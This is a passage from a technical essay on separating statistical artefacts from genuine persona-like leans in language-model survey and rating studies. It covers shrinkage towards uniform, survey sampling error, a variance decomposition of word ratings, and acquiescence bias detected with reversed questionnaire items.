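Shrinkage towards uniform also persists. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović et al., 2025) tested models on ten US datasets, including the 2023 edition of the same census survey, and averaged over option orders. On its scale, a uniform answer scores 0 and a model statistically indistinguishable from the survey scores 100. On questions that specified one characteristic of a person, such as age, the best models averaged 22 when the answer came from the probabilities of the option letters. When the prompt instead asked the model to choose a range for the probability, the best averaged 41. Some of the apparent shrinkage therefore comes from how the answer is read out. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) notes that the first-token probabilities of instruction-tuned models often disagree with the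 answers the same models write out.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared 45 models with human answers from 20 datasets. Its score is also 0 for a uniform answer, and it measures the percentage of the distance between the uniform and human distributions that the model removes. If shrinkage were a model's only error, its distance from the human distribution would be k times the uniform answer's distance, and its score would be 100(1 − k). The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, which corresponds to k = 0.59. The best base model, OLMo-2-32B, scored 15.9, or k = 0.84. But ten models scored below zero, which shrinkage alone can't produce for any k between 0 and 1, so those models must be making some other kind of error.

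One candidate is over-concentration, the opposite of shrinkage. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measured how often two independent answers to the same question match, and divided the model's rate by the human rate. Shrinkage always brings this ratio below 1. On three large surveys, the median ratio was between 1.6 and 2.9 for three of the four small instruction-tuned models they tested, so those models' answers were too concentrated. A much larger model, GPT-6 Sol, showed the same pattern in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026). It answered as a series of simulated citizens, and 98.8% of them placed one particular housing policy in their top two, against 33.7% of real respondents. Shuffling the options did not reduce the average error over seven questions, which was 33 points with shuffling and 31 without.

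As with coin flips, instruction tuning appears to cause much of the concentration. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) found that instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 were further from the target distributions than the pretrained versions on every task. Hu and colleagues found that tuning helped on questions where people mostly agree, but the gain shrank almost linearly as disagreement rose and eventually became a loss. They used token probabilities for base models and written percentages for tuned models, so their comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of the readout. These results suggest that k may well be negative for tuned models and is more likely to be positive and large for base models, where the case for a persona is hardest to make.

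### How shrinkage imitates a shared lean

Subtracting p from the shrinkage formula gives the residual:

r = q − p = k(u − p).

Suppose the cautious answers to two yes/no questions have targets of 0.9 and 0.8, and k is 0.5. The residuals are 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.9) = −0.20 and 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.8) = −0.15. The model appears reckless on both questions, although the formula has no term for caution.

Shrinkage towards uniform affects every way of measuring a shared lean. The mean signed residual becomes k times the gap between u and the average target. If the cautious answer's target averages 0.3 over a set of yes/no topics, k = 0.5 produces an apparent lean towards caution of +0.10.

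Suppose again that one model is tested on matched items, with forty described people each facing a decision about savings and a decision about surgery. Each residual is a straight-line function of its own target, so without noise the correlation between the two columns of residuals equals the correlation between the two columns of targets, whatever the value of k. A model with 5% shrinkage would then show the same correlation as one with 50%, though noise would dilute it more at 5%. If the people who are careful with money are also careful about surgery, that consistency alone will make the model's errors correlate.

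Suppose each model has its own k. The residuals on the two questions above are then −0.4k and −0.3k, which correlate perfectly over any set of models whose k differs. If one target were above uniform and the other below, the correlation would be −1. If each model also shrinks by the same amount in every format, k makes residuals correlate across contexts that share neither topic nor framing. k is then a common factor in the full sense, but it has nothing to do with temperament.

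### Separating shrinkage from a lean

One remedy is to choose the study's topics so that the trait-consistent answer is the majority answer in half of the contexts and the minority answer in the other half. Shrinkage then pushes the scores up as often as down, while a real lean pushes them all in the same direction.

| Target for the cautious answer | Residual from shrinkage alone (k = 0.5) | Residual with an added lean of 0.05 |
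|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.20 | −0.15 |
| 0.8 | −0.15 | −0.10 |
| 0.2 | +0.15 | +0.20 |
| 0.1 | +0.20 | +0.25 |
| Mean | 0.00 | +0.05 |

The balanced set recovers the lean exactly. An analyst using only the first two topics would have concluded that the cautious model was 0.125 less cautious than the population.

Counting majorities is only a rough guide, because the signed distances from uniform have to average to zero. Targets of 0.9 and 0.4 would still leave a mean residual of −0.075 at k = 0.5. For correlations across models, the distances have to average to zero within each context, so that k drops out of each model's average score there before the analyst correlates those averages. Balancing does not remove the effect of shrinkage on correlations between matched items within one model, and may even increase it, since a wider range of targets makes shrinkage contribute more variance.

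For matched items the analyst can fit the shrinkage and simulate what it would produce. The fit is a regression of the residuals on u − p, with the line forced through zero:

k = Σ r(u − p) / Σ (u − p)².

Next, the analyst simulates data from the fitted curve, adds independent biases as large as the scatter around it, draws the same number of answers as in the real study, and recalculates the correlation. Repeating this several thousand times gives the null distribution.

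Suppose the 40 people's targets have a standard deviation of 0.2 on each topic and correlate at 0.7, and that k is 0.5. Shrinkage then contributes a variance of 0.01 to each column of residuals. Independent biases with a standard deviation of 0.05 contribute 0.0025, and noise from 400 draws contributes about 0.0006. The expected correlation is 0.7 × 0.01/0.0131, or 0.53, even without a persona, so an observed correlation of 0.55 would be unremarkable. Yet the shuffling test described for coin flips would decisively reject chance, because shuffled columns of 40 items correlate at zero on average with a standard deviation of 0.16. Shuffling removes the correlation between the targets as well as any correlation between the biases, so the test's null hypothesis includes the assumption that people's targets are uncorrelated across topics.

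Alternatively, the analyst can subtract k(u − p) from every residual and correlate the remainders. In the example, the remainders consist of independent biases and noise, so their correlation should be about zero. Shrinkage of the fitted form can't explain any correlation that remains. The analyst can still use the simulation to check whether the fit has removed as much as it should.

### What the fit can remove by mistake

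Fitting a shrinkage curve can also remove a real lean. Suppose a model has no shrinkage but leans towards caution by 0.06 on three yes/no topics, where the cautious answer has targets of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Because all three targets are below 0.5, the lean looks like a pull towards uniform. The regression gives k = 0.26 and leaves an average remainder of less than 0.01, so the fit has removed about 86% of the lean. If topics with targets of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and the same lean are added, the regression gives k = 0 and the whole lean remains. Balancing the targets around 0.5 therefore prevents this error in the fit, as well as protecting the mean.

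More flexible curves remove more of the lean being tested for. An intercept would remove any constant lean by construction. A lean that adds a constant to the log odds shifts evenly divided questions most and lopsided ones least, so it forms a hump when plotted against the target, and a curve that can bend will fit the hump and remove it. *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing* (Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a flexible correction that takes a model's repeated answers and an encoding of the question, and is trained on real human answers to predict the population's average. It cut prediction error by up to 58%. This is useful for making simulated surveys accurate, but such a correction cannot separate shrinkage from letter bias, skewed text or a persona, and any correlation left afterwards would be hard to interpret.

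A smaller error on each question also doesn't guarantee accurate correlations between questions. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of making models answer the World Values Survey as particular groups. A fine-tuned model matched the distribution of answers to each question better. A model with a persona written into its prompt reproduced the correlations between questions slightly better, but neither model matched the human correlations.

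The safest fit is probably the least flexible one that works, with a single k for each model and framing and no intercept. Better still, the analyst can estimate k on questions where no answer expresses the trait, such as how people travel to work, and apply it to questions where some answer does, so that the trait cannot influence the curve. This assumes that the model shrinks equally on both kinds of question. The assumption is partly testable, because the residuals from both kinds should fall along the same slope when plotted against u − p.

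### Population or training text

So far p has been the share of the population that gives an answer, but a pure predictor matches the text that follows such prompts in its training data. Questions with lettered options and the word "Answer", like the census prompts, come mostly from exams and quizzes and are unlikely to come from completed census forms. In exams and quizzes, the correct letter varies more or less evenly. If so, a near-uniform answer to the census question about sex might be quite a good prediction, and its misfit with the census would reveal little about how the model represents the population. The preference for A and I in small models may likewise come from ordinary English text.

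Writing p(text) for the training-text target and p(pop) for the population target, the residual against the population splits into two parts:

q − p(pop) = [q − p(text)] + [p(text) − p(pop)].

The second part comes from the choice of target, not from the model. Suppose that the population divides evenly on ten political issues, but 60% of the relevant training text favours the left-leaning answer. Measured against the population, a perfect predictor of that text has a residual of +0.10 on every issue, so the mean signed residual is +0.10 with no spread between topics. One would expect the same pattern from a strong political persona. If the target is the training text instead, all ten residuals are zero.

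In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that such skews are real. They sampled documents from the training data of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and used other language models to classify them. Left-leaning documents were 1.7 to 2.6 times as common as right-leaning ones in the pretraining data, and up to 6.3 times as common in OLMo 3's post-training data. They also classified the documents' stances on eight policy issues, from migration to the welfare state, and compared these with the models' own stances on 239 statements, each in 72 versions. The documents' stances and the models' stances correlated at 0.88, and the relationship was already present in most of the base models.

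This is good evidence that shared political residuals can come from text, but weaker evidence that text explains all of them. If the eight issues are treated as independent points, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.46 to 0.98. A persona could also have added the same amount to every issue, which would not change the correlation. Ruling that out would require comparing levels, but a document's stance and the probability of an answer are on different scales.

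*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) comes closer to a usable training-text target. It counted word sequences and co-occurrences in OLMo 2's training corpus, used the counts to predict which verb tense goes with which year, and compared these predictions with the model's probabilities. The model agreed with the predictions better than with a random baseline. Counting works for short phrases, but a full survey question is unlikely to occur often enough to count. An instruction-tuned model's base version can serve as a rough substitute if the wording and readout are the same, although the target then includes the base model's letter bias and shrinkage. If a base model's corpus has not been released, there may be no good substitute.

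Anyone who uses the model to simulate a survey needs to know about a lean relative to the population, whatever its cause. A lean relative to the training text is better evidence for a persona, since prediction alone does not explain it. Comparing the model's answers with either target cannot distinguish a pure predictor from a persona that reproduces the average writer in the corpus.

### Error in the survey itself

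If a survey samples N respondents independently, its estimate of p has a sampling error e with variance p(1 − p)/N. Suppose an analyst asks one model the same questions under two framings and correlates the residuals (the model's probability minus the survey's estimate) across questions. Both residuals for a question contain −e, so their covariance includes the variance of e even if the model's own errors under the two framings are unrelated.

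For 1,000 respondents and p = 0.5, the variance of e is 0.25/1,000 = 0.00025. If the residuals would otherwise be independent with a standard deviation of 0.05, each has a variance of 0.0025 from that source. The expected correlation is

0.00025/(0.0025 + 0.00025) = 0.09.

So the survey error alone produces a correlation of about 0.09. That is small, but analysts often want answers from particular groups, which have fewer respondents. The correlation is 0.33 with 200 respondents and 0.50 with 100. With the 3.2 million respondents of the census study, it is negligible. In a correlation across models, e drops out, as does any other baseline that all the models share.

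The same respondents usually answer many questions, so a single sampling error can affect several topics. A sample that happens to include too many cautious people will overstate caution about both savings and surgery. The covariance between the two errors is the covariance between people's answers to the two questions, divided by N. In the example above, if those answers correlate at 0.3 across people, 100 respondents would give a spurious correlation of about 0.15 between topics.

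Large human samples reduce the chance error in the target. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) estimates its human distributions from the full dataset even where it tests the models on a small sample of respondents, and Hu and colleagues did not combine characteristics such as age and gender because the groups would become too small. Plečko and colleagues resample the survey respondents to see how far the target could move by chance, and give the full score to any model within that range. This allowance suits scoring one question at a time, but it does not remove an error that two residuals share.

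The analyst can remove the spurious covariance by splitting the respondents at random into two halves and using one half as the target for the first framing or topic and the other half for the second. The two sampling errors are then independent, so the spurious covariance is zero on average. Each target is noisier, however. With 500 respondents in each half, the variance of e doubles to 0.0005 and the observed correlation is 0.83 times the true one, which the correction for attenuation can fix. Any one split is arbitrary, so it is better to average the results over many random splits. Splitting doesn't remove errors that both halves share, such as those from a survey that reaches too few young people or a question that respondents misread.

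## Word ratings: separating a model's particular deviations from its overall bias and from noise

Part of the scatter around a shrinkage curve fitted to a model's survey answers may be stable, although the simulations for census questions treated it as random. For example, a model might consistently rate the word "storm" as more exciting than other models do, yet agree with them about most other words. Such a deviation depends on the question's subject, so it is better evidence of the model's character than a general preference for high numbers is. Finding these deviations requires separating them from that preference and from sampling noise.

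In the preprint *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) attempted this with single words. They asked 10 open-weight, instruction-tuned models with 14 to 235 billion parameters to rate 107,083 words on 14 scales that researchers had developed with people. The scales cover how exciting a word is (arousal), how positive (valence), how concrete, how funny, how masculine or feminine, how relevant to morality or to social life, how strongly people experience what it refers to through each of five senses, and (on two scales) how early people learn it. Each prompt described a scale, gave one word and asked for a single number. Each model rated every word five times on each scale, for a total of about 74.9 million ratings.

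Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier that identified which of five models wrote a text, with 97.1% accuracy. But Kriegmair and Wulff point out that such classifiers rely mostly on style, such as favourite phrases and formatting. Models could therefore be easy to tell apart and still agree about everything.

### The parts of a rating

Kriegmair and Wulff fitted a crossed random-effects model to each scale separately. "Crossed" means that every model rates every word. "Random effects" means that the analysis treats the effects of words and models as draws from distributions and estimates how widely each distribution spreads. The rating of word i by model j on repetition k is

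y(i, j, k) = μ + τ(i) + β(j) + ι(i, j) + ε(i, j, k).

Here μ is the mean rating on the scale, and τ(i) is how far the models as a group place word i above or below it. The effect β(j) is model j's tendency to rate everything high or low. The interaction ι(i, j) is how far model j departs from the other models on word i, after allowing for β(j). The residual ε is the difference between the rating in one repetition and the model's long-run average for that word. The four effects are independent, so their variances add up to the total variance, and each can be given as a share of it.

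Kriegmair and Wulff call β "bias" and ι "idiosyncrasy", and count only ι as individuality. The label "bias" is debatable. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces*, which applies the same decomposition to people, treats the equivalent of β as ambiguous, because someone who rates every voice as attractive may simply prefer high numbers or may really find voices attractive. *Warm, lively, rough?*, on reactions to artworks, describes two indices of private taste, only one of which includes the equivalent of β. If a model were cautious about everything, its caution would appear in β, and the mean signed residual would detect it. The interaction term, ι, can only reveal a persona that reacts more strongly to some things than to others.

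### Why each model answers five times

The interaction and the noise are both specific to one model and one word, so a single rating cannot separate them. In the invented ratings below, on a scale from 1 to 9, the word means are 6 for "storm" and 4 for "pillow", and the model means are 6 for A and 4 for B. Without an interaction or noise, each rating would equal the word mean plus the model mean minus the overall mean of 5.

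| Model and word | Single rating | Expected from the means | Leftover | Five ratings, if the leftover is stable | Five ratings, if it is noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, storm | 8 | 7 | +1 | 8, 8, 7, 8, 9 | 8, 6, 7, 7, 7 |
| A, pillow | 4 | 5 | −1 | 4, 4, 5, 3, 4 | 4, 6, 5, 4, 6 |
| B, storm | 4 | 5 | −1 | 4, 3, 4, 5, 4 | 4, 5, 6, 5, 5 |
| B, pillow | 4 | 3 | +1 | 4, 4, 3, 4, 5 | 4, 2, 3, 2, 4 |

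Both sets of five begin with the same single ratings. In the first set, the averages are 8, 4, 4 and 4, so the leftovers remain. In the second set, the averages are 7, 5, 5 and 3, which are exactly the values predicted from the means, so the leftovers are zero.

With K repetitions, the variance of the leftovers, calculated from the averages, has an expected value of σ²(ι) + σ²(ε)/K. The spread of the five ratings around their own average gives an estimate of σ²(ε), so one can subtract the noise:

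σ²(ι) ≈ (variance of the leftovers) − σ²(ε)/K.

For the first set, this gives 4 − 0.5/5 = 3.9. For the second, it gives 0 − 0.75/5 = −0.15, which counts as zero. (The variance of the leftovers is the sum of their squares divided by the degrees of freedom, and a table of two models and two words has only one degree of freedom.) With a single rating per cell, we can't estimate the noise, so we can't separate it from the model's particular deviations. Stanford AIMS Lab makes the same point about benchmarks, where one graded answer isn't enough to distinguish an unusual strength on a question from a lucky guess.

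Many studies collect only one rating per item from each model, so they can't separate a model's stable deviations on particular items from noise. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored the same set of calls on several constructs. Differences between the calls accounted for 34.4% of the variance on average, and for only 4% on one construct. The rest came from overall differences between models and from a residual that combines stable disagreement about particular calls with any noise. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) avoids this problem in human data by using answers from two occasions and counting only the deviations that appear both times.

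Always taking a model's most likely answer also removes the noise, but it discards the rest of the model's answer distribution. Kriegmair and Wulff compared this method with averaging five sampled ratings. The averaged ratings correlated more closely with human ratings for all ten models, with a mean difference in correlation of 0.032.

### How large the interaction is

Averaged over the 14 scales, the words accounted for 32.1% of the variance and the interaction for 16.9%. Overall bias and noise made up the remaining 51%. Even if that 51% were all noise, about 62% of the leftover variance in an average of five ratings would be stable on a scale with these average shares. For single ratings, the stable share could be as low as 25%.

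The interaction's share of the variance ranged from 4.8% for valence to 34.0% for gender association, with arousal second highest at 22.6%. Each share also depends on the size of the other components, so these figures don't necessarily mean that models disagree more about particular words' gender association than about their valence. Suppose that on each of two scales the interaction has a variance of 0.2, and bias and noise together add another 0.2. If the words contribute 0.2 on the first scale and 3.6 on the second, the interaction's share is 33% on the first and 5% on the second, although the models disagree equally about particular words. The gender and valence scales may differ in a similar way. Most words are neither masculine nor feminine, so they may not vary much on the gender scale, whereas Kriegmair and Wulff report that agreement about the words dominates the variance in valence.

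Valence also had a different format from the other 13 scales. The models rated how positive each word was and, in a separate prompt, how negative, and the score was the difference. Any tendency to give high numbers that affected both ratings equally would have cancelled out, which could not happen on the other scales.

### The no-interaction null

A variance cannot be negative, so when the true variance is zero, its estimate can only err upwards. Some data sets simulated with no interaction will therefore produce a small positive estimate. For the same reason, the usual chi-squared threshold is wrong for comparing a model that includes the interaction with one that omits it. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that the correct reference distribution has half its weight at exactly zero.

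Kriegmair and Wulff instead built the null distribution by simulation, using a parametric bootstrap. For each scale, they

1. took the estimated variances of the word effects, the model effects and the noise;
2. drew new effects and new noise with those variances, and added them up without an interaction to make a data set of the original size;
3. fitted the full model, including the interaction, to the simulated data and recorded the interaction variance it found.

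They repeated this 100 times per scale. The upper bound of the simulated interactions was below 0.033% of the variance on every scale, while the smallest observed interaction was 4.8%. All 14 p-values were below 0.01.

This is very strong evidence that the models differ repeatably on particular words. But with 5.4 million ratings per scale, an interaction of only 0.1% would also have exceeded the simulated bound, so the size of the interaction is more informative than the p-value.

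The test cannot show whether a model's deviations on different scales are related. Suppose each model had a fixed set of 107,083 random deviations for arousal, another independent set for humour, and so on. Every deviation would be repeatable, and the bootstrap would reject its null on all 14 scales, but a model's deviation on a word's arousal would be unrelated to its deviation on the same word's humour. The no-interaction null therefore has the same limitation as the perfect-predictor null for coin flips. A test of coherence needs a counterpart of the independent-bias null, which one can build by pairing one model's deviations on one scale with a different model's deviations on the other scales.

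### Predicting one scale from the other thirteen

The study's second analysis makes this kind of comparison and is the part closest to a correlation across contexts. It resembles the matched-item correlation within a single model, with words as rows and scales as columns.

Kriegmair and Wulff first estimated every ι(i, j), pulling noisy estimates towards zero. They then took one model and one scale, and predicted the model's deviations on that scale from its deviations on the other 13. They used ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients and copes well with overlapping predictors. They fitted it to four fifths of the words, tested it on the remaining fifth, and rotated until every word had served as a test. The result is an R², the share of the variance in the deviations that the prediction explains. They also predicted the same deviations from those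 of each of the other nine models on the same 13 scales. The specificity ratio is

specificity ratio = R² from the model's own deviations / mean R² from the other models' deviations.

The ratio is about 1 if a model's own deviations are no more useful than another model's. Averaged over the scales, it ranged from 1.74 to 3.43 across the ten models. If the models were independent and each was equally likely to fall above or below 1, all ten would exceed 1 with a probability of about 1 in 1,000. So the deviations on different scales seem to be linked in a way partly specific to each model.

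The same analysis of the raw ratings gave lower ratios, from 1.16 to 1.49. Kriegmair and Wulff compare the two sets of ratios to show that the signal is in the interaction. But raw ratings include the consensus about each word, which any model can supply, so the ratio should rise when the consensus is removed. For example, own and other predictions might explain 60% and 50% of the variance in raw ratings, a ratio of 1.2, but 20% and 10% of the variance in deviations, a ratio of 2. A ratio of 2 could also come from 2% and 1%, so the strength of the link is unclear without the R² values.

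The ratios are also much lower than they would be if every model had a fingerprint of its own. If the ten models' deviations were unrelated before the analysis subtracted the group's average, the subtraction would leave a correlation of −1/9 between any two models' deviations, and the ratio of a model's own R² to another model's would be about 81. At the observed ratios, other models' deviations explain between 29% and 57% as much as the model's own. This suggests that the models differ mostly in their positions along a few shared dimensions. Two models at opposite ends of a dimension predict each other well, because R² ignores the sign. Kriegmair and Wulff describe the fingerprints as unique to each model, which seems too strong.

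Some of the scales are also closely related. The prompts for the five sensory scales differ only in the name of the sense, and two other scales concern the age at which people learn a word. So for seven of the 14 scales, the predictors included at least one scale closely related to the target. Predicting haptic ratings from visual ones is a much weaker test of coherence than predicting humour ratings from morality ratings. Holding out each group of related scales together would make the test stricter.

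### What else could make the deviations cohere

A model's deviations could be coherent because of how it understands words rather than because of its temperament. For example, "adder" can mean a snake or a circuit that adds numbers. A model that reads it as the snake will probably rate it as more exciting, easier to see and less abstract than a model that reads it as the circuit. Its deviations will agree across scales because they all come from one reading of the word. The largest set of human ratings in the study covers 37,056 words, about a third of the models' list, so the full list presumably includes many rare or ambiguous words. Putting each word in a short sentence that fixes its meaning would remove this explanation.

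Putting words in sentences can introduce irrelevant influences, though. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) asked several open models to choose "he" or "she" for a person in a sentence, such as a mechanic who phones a customer. They then added a preceding sentence with a pronoun for the customer. This pronoun was irrelevant to the mechanic's gender, but it became the best predictor of the model's choice, and the correlation with human gender stereotypes weakened or disappeared. One of the models, gpt-oss-20b, was also among Kriegmair and Wulff's ten. The test used pronouns rather than ratings, but it gives some reason to doubt that the large interaction for gender association would persist in running text. Testing each word in several different sentences would show how much of the interaction persists.

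Models may also differ in how much of a scale they use. If one model spreads its ratings 20% more widely than the group, a word that the group places 2 points above the mean gets an extra 0.4, and a word 2 points below loses 0.4. β cannot account for this because it shifts all words equally, so the difference goes into the interaction. The same problem occurs in panels of food tasters. *Taking individual scaling differences into account by analyzing profile data* (2015) found such differences in 45.3% of 8,619 rated attributes, and proposes giving each rater a separate slope on the items' average ratings. Adding this slope to the word-rating model would separate differences in spread from disagreement about particular words.

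Ordinary stretching is probably a minor part of the average interaction. The variance it adds is the variance of the slopes times the variance of the word effects. If slopes differ between models with a standard deviation of 0.2, stretching adds 0.04 × 32.1%, or 1.3% of the total variance, compared with an observed interaction of 16.9%. Models reading a scale backwards would add far more. The arousal prompt put "excited" at 1 and "calm" at 9, the reverse of the usual direction. If one model in ten had missed the reversal, the resulting interaction variance would be more than half that of the word effects. Arousal had the second-largest interaction, so its slopes are worth checking first.

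Stretching can also carry over between scales. *Multiplicative decomposition of the scaling effect in the Mixed Assessor Model* splits each taster's spread into a part specific to the attribute and an overall part that reflects how the taster generally scores. If a model had such an overall habit, its deviations on one scale would help predict its deviations on another, because both would follow the consensus about the words. But the deviations of any other model that stretched or compressed its ratings would also follow the consensus, and would predict almost as well. Stretching therefore doesn't easily explain why all ten specificity ratios exceed 1.7.

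The prompts are a more serious problem. Each scale had one fixed wording (valence had one for each of its two questions), and all asked for a number in much the same way. If a model's response to that format varies from word to word, the analysis counts that variation as part of the interaction, and it may also help one scale predict another. As with coin flips, more repetitions would not reveal this, but varying the framing would.

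Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, shows what that condition adds. Eleven models rated the same 189 interviews under five wordings and three answer formats. The interaction between model and format accounted for 15.8% of the variance, which a study with a single format would have counted as the models' overall bias. The interaction between model and participant, the counterpart of ι, accounted for 8.1%. Lin cautions that it may reflect differences in how models use the scale as well as in how they rank people. Reversing the meaning of the answer letters also changed the decision for a median of 21% of participants, even when each rater had to select the same number of people. In a study with one format, these participant-level effects would be included in ι. For word ratings, the corresponding test would be to predict a model's deviations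 on one scale in one format from its deviations on other scales in a different format.

The word-rating study measures each model's deviation from the consensus of all ten models, not from a target distribution, so these deviations are also not residuals in the sense used so far. If nine models rate a word 4 and the tenth rates it 6, the consensus is 4.2, so the tenth model deviates by +1.8 and the others by −0.2. If people rate the word 6, only the tenth model has no error. As with a correlation across models, the deviations would not reveal a persona that all ten models shared, in this case because μ and τ would absorb it. A different set of models would also change every deviation.

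Human ratings could supply the missing target. They cover between 751 words (morality) and 37,056 (concreteness). The models' ratings correlated with them at only 0.48 to 0.67 on average, so the models may share some errors. Subtracting the mean human rating from the mean model rating gives a trait score as defined earlier, with the numbers on the scale as the weights. This works directly where people and models used the same scale. Valence scores would need converting first, because the human scores run from 0 to 1 and come from choosing the most and least positive of four words.

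Finally, all ten models had been through post-training, so the study cannot show whether their particular deviations come from the text they learned to predict or from their training as assistants. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, which shares an author with the study, calls for future work on base models. A natural next step is to test the base version of each model with identical prompts, reading the ratings from the probabilities of the numbers because a base model may not reply with one. One could then predict the tuned model's deviations on one scale from its base version's deviations on the others. If the base version predicted them better than unrelated models did, at least some of the tuned model's particular deviations would predate post-training. OLMo-3.1, one of the ten, would be a good model to start with because its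 developers have released its training data, so one could also check whether its unusual ratings reflect how its corpus uses the words.

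## Forward and reversed questions: a sign test for response bias

In the word-rating study, a model's tendency to rate everything high could reflect either its view of the words or a preference for high numbers. Designers of personality questionnaires separate the two by reversing some of the questions. Someone who worries a lot should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool", while someone who agrees regardless of content, a habit psychologists call acquiescence, will agree with both. The first item is forward-keyed for neuroticism, the trait of being easily worried or upset, because agreement indicates more of the trait, and the second is reverse-keyed because agreement indicates less.

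In the preprint *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) applied this idea to 56 instruction-tuned models, 46 open-weight and 10 proprietary. They gave each model a 300-item inventory of five broad personality traits and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. Answers run from 1 to 5, and between 40% and 60% of the items for each trait are reversed. They presented each item in a separate conversation, with the model set to return its most likely answer.

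### Trait and bias in one respondent

Meyer and colleagues write the answer of respondent i to item j as

x(i, j) = M + k(j)(θ(i) − M) + b(i) + ε(i, j).

M is the midpoint of the scale, here 3. The keying k(j) is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reversed one, θ(i) is the respondent's trait, b(i) is the response bias, and ε(i, j) is whatever is specific to that respondent and item. Averaging over many items leaves almost none of ε, so the forward mean F and the reversed mean R are

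F = θ + b and R = 2M − θ + b.

The trait enters the two means with opposite signs and the bias enters both with the same sign. Half the difference therefore recovers the trait, and half the sum recovers the bias:

θ = M + (F − R)/2 and b = (F + R)/2 − M.

If a respondent averages 4.2 on the forward neuroticism items and 2.6 on the reversed ones, the trait estimate is 3 + 0.8 = 3.8, and the bias is 3.4 − 3 = +0.4. A respondent who answers 5 to everything has a trait estimate of 3, the midpoint of the scale, and a bias of +2. On an inventory with only forward items, this second respondent would appear as neurotic as the scale allows.

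The sum and the difference are easy to confuse. *Probable but Not Valid* corrects an earlier audit of models as survey respondents. That audit measured agreement as the forward mean minus the reversed mean, which grows when a respondent follows the content. Its human file also stored the answers to 13 reversed items already flipped, while its model file did not, which roughly doubled the apparent gap between models and people on those items. After flipping, the sum and the difference swap roles. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), for example, flips the reversed answers first and then takes the difference, which equals 2b. It found an "agree bias" of 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so b was about 0.3 for GPT-4 and 0.75 for the other two.

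### The sign of the covariance

With many respondents, one can correlate F with R. The midpoint is a constant, so

Cov(F, R) = Cov(θ + b, b − θ) = σ²(b) − σ²(θ).

A positive covariance means that respondents differ more in bias than in trait, and a negative one means the reverse. This holds even if trait and bias are correlated, because the two cross terms cancel.

As with coin flips, independent noise leaves the covariance unchanged on average but weakens the correlation. If trait and bias are unrelated, the correlation is

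ρ = [σ²(b) − σ²(θ)] / [σ²(b) + σ²(θ) + noise].

Without noise, bias accounts for a fraction (1 + ρ)/2 of the variance between respondents. Suppose the bias variance is 0.16, the trait variance is 0.04, and each answer has a noise variance of 0.9.

| Items of each keying | Covariance | Correlation | Apparent bias share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.12 | 0.60 | 80% |
| 30 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 76% |
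| 3 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 62% |

Noise pulls the bias share towards 50%, so if bias dominates in models and trait dominates in people, it makes the two groups look more alike than they are. Meyer and colleagues consider this effect negligible with at least 24 forward and 24 reversed items per trait.

### Results for models and people

The correlations had opposite signs in the two groups for all five traits.

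| Trait | 56 models (95% interval) | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 (0.58 to 0.83) | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 (0.45 to 0.77) | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 (0.69 to 0.88) | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 (0.42 to 0.75) | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 (0.51 to 0.80) | −0.82 |

Bias therefore accounts for 81% to 90% of the variance between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the variance between people. Five models gave the same number to every item, but removing them only lowered the correlations to between +0.55 and +0.74. The intervals are probably too narrow, because they were computed as if different sizes of one model family were independent respondents. Their lowest bound, 0.42, still corresponds to a bias share of 71%.

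Larger models were only slightly less biased. Among the open-weight models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters, the correlation between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count was between −0.14 and −0.25 and was not significant for any trait. Proprietary models were less biased than open-weight ones, significantly so for agreeableness and neuroticism. Their typical bias matched the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice the human median on openness and extraversion.

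Those last figures suggest that the bias share depends on more than the amount of bias. The ten proprietary models also showed positive correlations, though weaker ones, even though their biases were not far above an ordinary person's. Their traits must therefore vary much less than people's do. A high bias share can come from strong bias or from models having very similar traits, and similar traits seem to matter a good deal for the best models.

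### Reliability that comes from bias

Psychologists usually judge whether a set of items measures one thing by how strongly the items correlate after flipping the reversed ones. Cronbach's α, the standard reliability coefficient, is a function of the average of those correlations and the number of items. But a bias also makes items correlate, and how much it does so depends on the keying. For a long instrument with a proportion p of reversed items, the average correlation between items is approximately

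[σ²(θ) + (1 − 2p)² σ²(b)] / [σ²(θ) + σ²(b) + σ²(ε)].

Suppose trait accounts for 10% of the variance of a single answer, bias for 50% and noise for 40%. With no reversed items, the average correlation is 0.60. With a quarter reversed it is 0.23, and with half reversed it is 0.10, because only the trait is left. The bias is removed by including items on which trait and bias push the answer in opposite directions, a property Meyer and colleagues call "response orthogonality".

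To test this prediction on 29 instruments, they added 24 measures of risk preference that 1,507 people had completed. Some of these measures were questionnaires and others were tasks, such as choices between lotteries. In a lottery task, the counterpart of a reversed item is a problem in which the risky option is labeled A rather than B, so that a preference for risk can be distinguished from a preference for one label.

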